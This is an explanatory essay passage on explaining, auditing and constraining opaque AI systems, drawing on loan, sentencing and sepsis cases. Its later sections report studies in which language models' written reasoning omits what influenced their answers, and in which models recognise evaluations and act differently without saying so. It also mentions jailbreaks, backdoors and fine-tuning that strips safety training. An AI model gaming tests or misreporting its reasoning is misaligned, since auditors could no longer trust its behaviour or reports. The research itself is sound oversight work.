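Some rankings get better when everyone knows the rules. A hotel owner who learns that guests rate cleanliness will clean the rooms, and cleanliness is part of what makes a hotel good. But a gift to charity is only a statistical sign of tax evasion, so an evader who learns that inspectors look for it could stop giving and still evade tax. Rudin argues that a system people can game was probably badly designed. That may be a fair criticism of a bank's system, but a tax inspector may have nothing better to go on than signs like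 this.

De Laat concludes that oversight bodies should see everything, affected individuals should receive a full explanation of decisions made about them, and the general public should normally not have full access. This would give a refused applicant what she needs to challenge a mistake. Everyone else would depend on the oversight bodies, which must exist and know what to look for.

### Feature attribution

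Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs. One popular method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose a black box scores an applicant on her income and her debt. To find her score on income alone, the method keeps her income, fills in debts from other applicants' records and averages the outputs. It does the reverse for debt. The results might be:

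| Information used | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither (the baseline) | 0.40 |
| Income alone | 0.60 |
| Debt alone | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.70 |

The method then adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order. If income comes first, it adds 0.20 and debt then adds 0.10. If debt comes first, it takes off 0.10 and income then adds 0.40. Each input's credit is its average effect:

income: (0.20 + 0.40)/2 = 0.30

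debt: (0.10 − 0.10)/2 = 0

The credits always add up to the difference between the final score and the baseline, which here is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. For n inputs, the credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when the method uses only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets to score, so software usually estimates the result from a sample.

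Debt changed the score in both orders, but its two effects cancelled out, leaving a credit of 0 that suggests debt did not matter. A second model ignores debt completely and scores the applicant 0.40 with no information, 0.70 on income alone, 0.40 on debt alone and 0.70 on both. Income again gets a credit of 0.30 and debt gets 0. An applicant therefore cannot tell from these credits whether her debt makes any difference to her score.

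The credits also depend on the baseline. If the bank compares her with approved applicants, whose average score might be 0.80, her credits must add up to −0.10 instead of 0.30, although neither she nor the model has changed.

LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record and runs the black box on each. It then fits a simple formula to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula describes how the model behaves for records like that applicant's and may be wrong for others.

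Rudin objects to such stand-in models mainly because they cannot match the original everywhere. If one did, the original would be unnecessary. If a stand-in agrees with the black box 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user does not know which.

Even a stand-in that agrees almost perfectly with the original model may rely on different factors. ProPublica fitted a formula that included race to COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She may be right about the formula, but ProPublica also compared error rates, and the gap in false alarms it found does not depend on the formula.

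Explanations of image classifiers can be even less informative. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other for a transverse flute. Neither map shows how the network used the highlighted parts.

Attribution can still catch crude mistakes. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine, not the patient's condition. She writes that an interpretable model, or even a post hoc explanation, would have exposed this. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* notes that explanations may raise clinicians'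 trust, lower it or leave it unchanged. It also notes that SHAP and LIME do not by themselves establish causes. A doctor who learns that asthma lowered a patient's risk score still needs to find out why.

### Counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. Rudin's example is a bank that tells an applicant she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. The method searches for the record x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) from the real record x, subject to the model's output f(x′) reaching the approval threshold. The search needs only the model's outputs, so it works on a black box.

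The loan formula from the first section makes it easy to follow each step. The applicant earns 40,000, has been five years in her job and has missed two payments, which gives her a score of 0.3 and a 57% chance of repaying. Suppose the bank approves anyone with at least 70%, which requires a score of about 0.85. She needs another 0.55, and could get it in any of these ways:

- one missed payment instead of two, which adds 0.9
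- an income of 54,000, which adds 0.56
- five and a half more years in her job, which adds 0.55

Which of these changes is smallest depends on how the bank compares a year in a job with 1,000 of income, and the model does not define that comparison. Some are also less useful to her than others. She cannot undo a missed payment, and five and a half years is a long wait. She might find a new job that pays 54,000, but that would reset her years in the job to zero. Her score would then be 2.16 + 0 − 1.8 = 0.36, or a 59% chance, and the bank would refuse her again. The original advice was correct about the formula, but it would work only if her income changed while everything else stayed the same.

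One advantage of a counterfactual over a Shapley value is that the bank can check it by running the altered record through the model, even if nobody understands how the model works. It also answers the kind of question that Zerilli and colleagues expect people to ask, which is why the bank refused the loan instead of approving it. But it describes only one alternative and does not show how the model would treat other applicants. The bank may also have retrained the model by the time this applicant applies again.

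### Interpretable models instead of explanations

Rudin recommends using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, where the calculation is itself the explanation, instead of explaining black boxes. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports a similar point from Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues, that the black box still makes the decision when a hospital adds a post hoc explanation to it.

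Her main example is a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from Florida data. The list predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or have more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for anyone else. In Broward County, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

The list looks like something an experienced clerk might write, but finding it was a hard computation. CORELS searches for the rule list f that minimises

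(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f)

If λ is 0.01, another rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. There are too many possible lists to test each one, so the program uses mathematical results to eliminate most of them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

A judge can see at once that this list leaves out how serious the current crime is. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who knows can decide separately how much weight to give the crime's seriousness.

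Rudin calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable. The comparison with COMPAS supports this less than it seems to, because experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine learning algorithm. Matching it does not show that a short list of rules can match a neural network.

Her work on New York City's electrical grid is better evidence. When she and her colleagues tried different algorithms on a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the results also helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models they found were simple. She also cites studies in which interpretable and standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

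Rudin makes her strongest claim about records like those in these cases, which have meaningful variables such as age, past arrests or the age of a cable. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains with images, but thinks developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. Zerilli and colleagues write that deep networks tend to outperform regression and decision trees, and Caruana's team gave up some accuracy when it chose a model it could read. Rudin has not shown that an interpretable model could do the work of a general-purpose chatbot, and it is hard to imagine a short list of rules that could.

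Where an interpretable model really is less accurate, the size of the loss matters. If it makes one more mistake per 100 cases, a bank with 10,000 applications will get 100 more of them wrong. The bank would have to weigh those against the mistakes that applicants and staff could catch by reading the model, which could easily be more numerous. With a cancer scan, few patients could check the calculation, and a missed tumour may be fatal.

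Rudin makes two proposals. The stronger one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The weaker proposal seems a good place to start, because it would produce the evidence that the dispute over accuracy lacks. Companies have little reason to collect that evidence voluntarily, since it is hard to charge for each use of a three-rule model that anyone can copy.

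### Inspecting a network's internals

When no interpretable model can replace a neural network, researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the network's parts do. They look for features, which are patterns of activity across many units that correspond to a concept. A technique called dictionary learning can find some of these features, but it requires a lot of computing.

Researchers can interfere with part of a model to find out what it does. In 2022, Meng and colleagues did this with a method called causal tracing. They asked a language model a factual question and recorded its internal activity. They then added noise until the model could no longer answer, and restored the recorded values in one part at a time to see which part brought the answer back. The results pointed to the middle layers. Later studies suggested that most facts are spread across the model, and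 other researchers questioned whether the method shows developers where to edit a fact.

Inspecting a model can reveal a process that its own account leaves out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one.

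This kind of work can answer a precise question about a particular output and test a suspicion that an outsider could not test by querying the system. But explaining how a model adds two numbers falls far short of explaining why it recommended refusing a loan.

### A language model's written reasoning

A language model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, in what developers call a chain of thought. This appears to give the applicant the plain-language reasons they asked for. Researchers test whether these are the real reasons by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the model mentions it.

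In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A), then asked a new question. The models became more likely to choose (A), even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning supported the wrong answer and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

Newer models trained to reason at length did better, but not well. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Developers have since replaced both models, so these figures do not measure current systems.

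The tests used questions that a model could answer without writing out its reasoning, so the written reasoning could easily leave out what influenced the answer. In a long calculation, the model may need the written steps to reach the result, so they are more likely to show how it got there, though they may still be incomplete.

A language model's written reasoning can misstate the basis for its decision, but so can a loan officer who judges by appearance and talks about income. The model's reasoning may therefore be no worse than the explanations people already accept, and it is easier to check. Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing a loan and writes that the applicant's debt is too high. The bank can lower the debt in the file, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again several times. If the model still recommends refusal every time, a letter citing her debt has not given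 the applicant a reason she can act on.

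## Testing an opaque system from outside

A bank can test its lending model from outside by lowering the debt in one applicant's file and running the model again. An auditor runs such tests systematically, compares the results with a stated standard, and reports the findings.

In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) sorts audits by who carries them out, what they test for, how and when. A company can audit itself, but if the team that built a product also checks it, he prefers to call that an evaluation. The standard for an audit may come from a law, a standards body or an ethical principle, and the auditor has to turn it into something measurable. To test a bank's model for sex discrimination, for example, an auditor might submit 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and count how often the decision changes. Other auditors read code, interview staff or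 ask users to donate records of what a system showed them.

Auditors can look for rare dangers in a system before its release and study its effects on real people afterwards. Some effects on society take years to appear, so an audit may miss them. Diakopoulos adds that an audit only supplies information, and a regulator, a court or the public still has to act on it.

### What each level of access allows

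*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists what auditors can do with different kinds of access. It distinguishes access to the model itself from "outside-the-box" access to the code, data and records around it.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input she chooses | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated trial and error |
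| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Parameters, the activity of every unit, gradients, further training | Gradient-based attacks, interpretability research, fine-tuning |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to the data or to a design decision |

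Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives concrete evidence about the system, works on any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. ProPublica had even less access when it examined COMPAS, since it could only collect scores the tool had already given.

Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful but think they miss too much, partly because there are too many possible inputs to test. If a loan application had 20 facts, each with only ten possible values, there would be 10²⁰ possible applications. The auditor has to guess where failures might be and may never try a jailbreak (a prompt worded to get round a model's safety training) or the trigger for a backdoor (behaviour that someone has trained into the model to appear only on a particular cue).

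White-box access makes the search more efficient. During training, the gradient shows which changes to the parameters would lower the loss. An auditor can instead keep the parameters fixed and calculate the gradient with respect to the input, to find the small changes to an image that would push the output furthest towards a mistake. This is harder with text, because a word cannot change by a small amount, but researchers have found approximate methods. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models in 2023, by working out the attack text on an openly available model and then trying it on the closed ones.

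An auditor who can train the model further can also look for abilities the developer has suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Someone who stole the parameters could do the same, so a model that refuses every dangerous request in a black-box test may still be dangerous if its parameters leak.

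Looking inside a model can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters users by agreeing with their politics. She can query it and either find examples of flattery or fail to find any. If she has white-box access, she can also train a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether a user has said they are conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not adapt its answers to that information. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect, and the classifier might fail only because the information takes a form it cannot detect.

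Auditors who can only query a system also struggle to locate faults. If a chatbot refuses a request, the auditor cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. Outside-the-box access, such as access to training data, can reveal problems that querying a model cannot. For example, researchers who searched widely used training datasets found images of child abuse that earlier checks had overlooked.

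Developers worry that auditors will leak their models or trade secrets, and a leak could also help people who want to misuse a model. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection:

- The auditor can send her analyses to the developer's servers, which run them and return the results without releasing the parameters.
- She can work in a secure room at the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites.
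- The law can impose confidentiality and ban conflicts of interest, as it does for financial auditors in the United States.

Remote access needs careful design, because someone could reconstruct a system's parameters from certain intermediate results without copying the file that stores them. But Casper and colleagues point out that AI companies regularly recruit researchers from competitors, so employees may be a bigger risk to trade secrets than auditors are.

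### How much passing tests can prove

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each case, and an auditor tests it on n cases drawn at random and independently from real use. The chance that it passes all of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If that chance is 5% or less, the auditor can rule out a failure rate of p or higher at 95% confidence. She needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So n has to be about 3/p.

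| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

A system that fails once in 10,000 cases would pass 1,000 random tests about 90% of the time. Reducing that chance to about 5% would take 30,000 tests. With 95% confidence, a thousand correct answers rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, because a system with a higher rate would fail at least one of the tests at least 95% of the time. If a chatbot with a 0.3% failure rate held 100,000 conversations a day, it would fail in 300 of them.

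An audit that allows for one failure needs about 47,400 tests to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the developer retrains the model to correct the failure, the auditor has to start again, because the earlier tests were run on a different model.

The calculation also requires independent tests. Suppose an auditor writes 300 questions and rewords each one 100 times, for a total of 30,000 prompts. If the model treats all versions of a question alike, she learns about as much as she would from 300 tests.

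The requirement that tests resemble real use is harder to meet. Divide the cases into types, and let pₖ be the failure rate on type k, wₖ its share of real use and tₖ its share of the tests. Then

failure rate in use = Σ wₖpₖ

failure rate in testing = Σ tₖpₖ

Suppose a system never fails on ordinary cases but fails on 10% of unusual ones, which make up 1% of real use. It then fails on average once in every 1,000 real cases. If only one test in 10,000 is unusual, a set of 30,000 tests contains about three unusual cases, and the system has a 74% chance of passing every test. An auditor would then report a failure rate below one in 10,000, when the actual rate is ten times that. If the test set contains no unusual cases, the results give no information about how the system handles them, however many tests it passes.

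Casper and colleagues write that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. One such assumption is that the test queries are a random sample of real use, which can be reasonable for a bank with a steady stream of similar applicants. It does not hold when people attack the system deliberately, because attackers do not pick prompts at random and many people may copy a published jailbreak. A failure that random testing would find once in a million prompts can then happen every day.

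The auditor also has to recognise a failure. The two medical audits that follow depended heavily on what the developer had counted as a correct answer.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

American hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used. They obtained its scores for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, and compared the scores with the patients' medical records. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

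If the score measured need fairly, black and white patients with the same score would be equally ill on average. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia at the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The share of black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

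The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its developer had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost the following year, and it did this well for both black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less a year on black patients than on white patients with the same number of illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill black patients were. Possible reasons for the lower spending include difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them.

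An auditor who judged the algorithm by the developer's own standard would have passed it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they had the patients' health records, and could explain it because they knew which label the developer had used. They did not need to interpret the model's parameters. A list of the factors behind each score might not have helped, because it would have been a correct explanation of how the algorithm predicted cost.

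To see how much the label mattered, they trained three models in the same way on different labels and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Trained to predict | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of active chronic conditions in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
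| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of black patients in the top group, which still accounted for much of the cost. None of the models came close to the 46.5% in the simulation, which used patients' actual conditions instead of predictions. Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

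Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the test on its national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include the improvements in a later version.

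### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can quickly damage organs, so hospitals want to detect it early. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The first version was a form of logistic regression, the same general kind of formula as the bank's three-variable loan score, but hospitals could not fully examine it because it was proprietary.

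Researchers at the University of Michigan published an external test of Epic's sepsis prediction tool in 2021. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, with sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The researchers measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it. Random scores would give 0.5. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, and the researchers found 0.63.

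At the alert threshold tested, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays. These included 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, so it missed 1,709, or 67%. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight of them to find one case. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis it flagged had not received antibiotics from their doctors in time.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic had not made a mistake in its analysis. The two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said Epic had built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and removed scores from patients whom the model flagged only after a clinician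 had acted.

A later Michigan study of the same version found that the model's measured accuracy depended heavily on when its predictions were made. *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, published by Becker's, reports that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only predictions from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected doctors' own suspicions. Testing on complete records gave the model information that doctors would not yet have had at the point when a warning could help.

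Becker's reports in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, before the critical study came out. Epic released the model in 2022 with an internationally agreed definition of sepsis, and hospitals could tune it to their own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's updated sepsis model on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37, so the first site would have missed more cases if it had used the second's threshold.

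At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. The model produces a score every 15 minutes, and if each score counts as a separate prediction, the result looks worse. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours. A hospital that wants a daily watchlist can use the per-patient figures, but the per-alert figures better reflect the workload of a nurse who must respond to every alert.

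The new test also has weaknesses. Its definition of sepsis requires doctors to have taken a culture and given antibiotics, so it leaves out cases that nobody treated. Doctors could see the alerts, which may have influenced whom they tested. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the model saved lives. They recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients before relying on it. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

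### Models that recognise a test

Language models can pick up signs of a test from the wording of a prompt, whereas a sepsis model's inputs, such as a patient's blood pressure, do not change because an auditor is checking the model. If a language model behaves better when those signs are present, its test results overstate how well it will behave in use. Cen and Alur list as an advantage of black-box audits that the results are sure to reflect a system's behaviour in practice, but such a model would be an exception.

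Researchers usually measure whether a model recognizes tests by having another language model search its written reasoning for statements that it is being tested. This method has become less reliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, version 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and version 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. The rate of unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the same versions, so an auditor who only read the reasoning would have concluded that recognition was becoming rarer. Asking also has a weakness, because the question may prompt a model to consider the possibility of a test when that played no part in its original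 answer.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found similar evidence in the internal activity of six open models. They compared each model's activity on prompts that began by saying it was talking to a real user with its activity on prompts that named an AI evaluator, and used the average difference to score new prompts. In every model, this score distinguished real conversations from honesty-test questions better than chance, although at least 93.9% of each model's replies to the test showed no sign that the model had recognised it. The score may partly reflect differences in style between test questions and ordinary conversation.

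Being able to inspect a model's internals does not yet solve the problem. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention this in its written reasoning. They tried three kinds of methods for reading the model's internal activity, none of which was given the sign's meaning. None could reliably predict when the sign would appear. The sign was also an imperfect measure of whether the model had recognised a test. When the researchers had told the model only that it belonged to the family of models that uses the sign, the sign appeared in nearly every answer to one multiple-choice exam but in only 5% of answers to one set of harmful requests. It also appeared in about 15% of answers in ordinary conversations.

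It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schoen and others in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. They also cite a 2026 study of open models that found small effects at most. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that leading models responded differently to the same task depending on who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously.

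The earlier calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the tests and never fails those, but fails the rest at the same rate p as in real use. Its failure rate in testing is then (1 − r)p, and n passes rule out only rates above

3 / [(1 − r)n]

If the model recognises half of 30,000 tests, passing all of them rules out only failure rates above 1 in 5,000, instead of above 1 in 10,000. An auditor could compensate by running twice as many tests. But if the model recognises every test of a particular danger, more tests of that kind will not help. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

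The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, suggests sampling what a model does when nothing indicates that it is being tested. Records of real use would provide such samples. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this does not let anyone anticipate new problems. By the time a real cyberattack appears in the records, it is too late to prevent it, so rare and serious dangers still need artificial tests.

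### Auditors who depend on the developer

The hospital audits did not need the developers' cooperation, because the hospitals held both the scores and the medical records. A company that uses a language model may hold comparable records of its own conversations. But before release, only the developer has the model. As Diakopoulos notes, outside auditors can test a system before release only if the developer invites them or the law requires the test.

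A developer who gives an auditor access to a system also controls how long the auditor has to test it. If an auditor wants to run 30,000 tests and a person needs five minutes to judge each result, the judging takes 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work for one person. Another model could judge the results faster, but the auditor would have to check that model's accuracy too. If the developer allows only a week, the auditor has to accept a weaker conclusion or ask a narrower question.

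Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with access similar to that of internal risk teams and the right to publish their findings. This would partly meet Casper and colleagues' demand for deeper access. Chiodo agrees that auditors need to talk to staff, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he fears that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law quoted by Krywko, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

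Financial auditors also work on their clients' premises, so American law has rules on their independence and a board that sets common standards for them. Krywko reports that AI auditing still has no agreed standard for what a rigorous audit involves. An evaluator who complains about access can therefore cite little beyond the company's promise.

Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could also remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from published findings. He says it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial, and a reader who sees only the published version cannot check why a passage is missing.

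## Limiting and supervising a system while it runs

An audit describes how a system behaved during testing, but the deployer then has to run it on cases that nobody tested. While it runs, the deployer can reject certain inputs, block certain outputs, restrict the system's permissions or switch it off. These external controls work even if nobody understands the system's internals. For example, a bank can cap the size of the loans its model may approve, whether the model is a three-variable formula or a neural network. A quality like fairness is much harder to express as a limit that a program can check.

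### Turning a value into checks

*Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a two-stage method for deriving such limits from moral values. In the interpretation stage, people decide what a value means in a particular setting, write it down as concrete rules called norms, and turn each norm into requirements on the system's inputs and outputs. These requirements are the glass box, which people can inspect even though they cannot see inside the system. In the observation stage, they check whether the system meets the requirements, using formal proof, simulation or monitoring.

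Each step from a value to a norm takes the form "X counts as Y in context C". A bank might decide that, for its customers, asking only for information the tax agency already holds counts as respecting privacy. A program can enforce this norm with an input check that rejects any data not on the tax agency's list. A customer who thinks the norm is too weak can see which step to dispute.

The main example in the paper is a system that decides on mortgages. Fairness here means that the bank should not run a high risk of losing its money, and that a customer who can afford a mortgage should get one. Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest two norms. The first obliges the bank to grant a mortgage if the loan is less than 70% of the property's execution value, roughly what a forced sale would bring in, because the bank could then recover its money even after costs. The second obliges it to do so if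 the monthly payments are less than 30% of the customer's expected income. Both norms only rule out refusals, so the bank may still lend to someone who meets neither condition.

Suppose three people apply to borrow over 25 years at 5% interest, each for a property with an execution value of 240,000:

| Applicant | Loan | Share of execution value | Monthly payment | Monthly income | Share of income | May the bank refuse? |
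|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180,000 | 75% | 1,052 | 4,000 | 26% | No, because of the second norm |
| B | 180,000 | 75% | 1,052 | 3,200 | 33% | Yes |
| C | 150,000 | 62.5% | 877 | 1,500 | 58% | No, because of the first norm |

A monitoring program needs only these figures and the system's decision, not its parameters. If the bank's neural network refuses applicant A, the program can raise an alarm before the bank sends the refusal letter.

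Applicant C's case shows a problem with the norms themselves. Taken literally, the first norm obliges the bank to lend to someone whose payments would take up 58% of her income, because the bank could sell the house if she stopped paying. The bank could instead forbid refusals only when an applicant passes both tests, but then it could refuse A, who can afford the loan. Aler Tubella and colleagues, who do not claim that these norms are the best, argue that writing norms down makes such choices explicit, so that people can debate them. If the bank instead trained a network on its past decisions, the same choices would be hidden in the parameters.

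Values can also conflict. Suppose applicant A is expecting a child and plans to work part-time, which will cut her income by 25%. Her payments would then take up 35% of her reduced income. The bank would like to know this before it lends, but the privacy norm prevents it from asking. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect that a bank which asks for less information will lend more cautiously, so customers could choose between banks with different priorities.

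### Setting the limits

A limit can work well for years and then fail when conditions change. Aler Tubella and colleagues give the example of a rule that a mortgage rate may never exceed 1.5 times the central bank's rate. When the central bank's rate is 4%, the bank can charge up to 6%. When it falls to zero, the bank cannot charge any interest. Capping the rate at two percentage points above the central bank's avoids this, but they think this limit may be too loose to guarantee much fairness. A bank could stay within it and still charge similar customers quite different rates.

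Fairness between customers is harder to monitor, because the program has to compare decisions with each other. In the paper's example, customers should get the same decision if they are in the same five-year age bracket, their monthly incomes differ by no more than $100 and their loans by no more than $5,000. The number of possible pairs among n applicants is n(n − 1)/2. With 10,000 applicants, that makes

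10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs

and with a million applicants it makes about 500 billion. Aler Tubella and colleagues call this kind of check very inefficient. A computer could still compare three numbers for 50 million pairs fairly quickly, and it could skip most pairs by first sorting the applicants by age. The cost becomes prohibitive if similarity requires human judgement. At one minute per pair, 10,000 applicants would take a person more than 800,000 hours.

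The rule also has a logical flaw. Suppose 21 applicants aged 30 to 34 each ask for $150,000, and their monthly incomes run from $3,000 to $5,000 in steps of $100. Each must get the same decision as the next, so the bank must approve or refuse all 21, even though the highest earner makes $2,000 a month more than the lowest. The bank could avoid this by making decisions gradual, for example by letting the interest rate change only slightly with each $100 of income.

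Someone also has to decide which facts make two customers similar. If the bank compares incomes over the next ten years instead of the next year, it favours people with permanent jobs, because temporary staff cannot guarantee what they will earn. A program that enforces a badly chosen norm will not detect unfairness that the norm permits. If a hospital had defined fairness as treating patients with the same expected cost alike, its monitor would have found no fault in the health algorithm that underestimated how ill black patients were.

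Aler Tubella and colleagues left building a Glass-Box to future research. Their paper shows how to connect a value to a check but gives no evidence on how often a working version would catch real violations or raise false alarms.

### Blocking an action before it happens

If a monitor finds that a bank has wrongly refused someone, the bank can send a correction, but a robot may do something that nobody can undo. Some designers have therefore put a check between the robot's decision and its motors or weapons.

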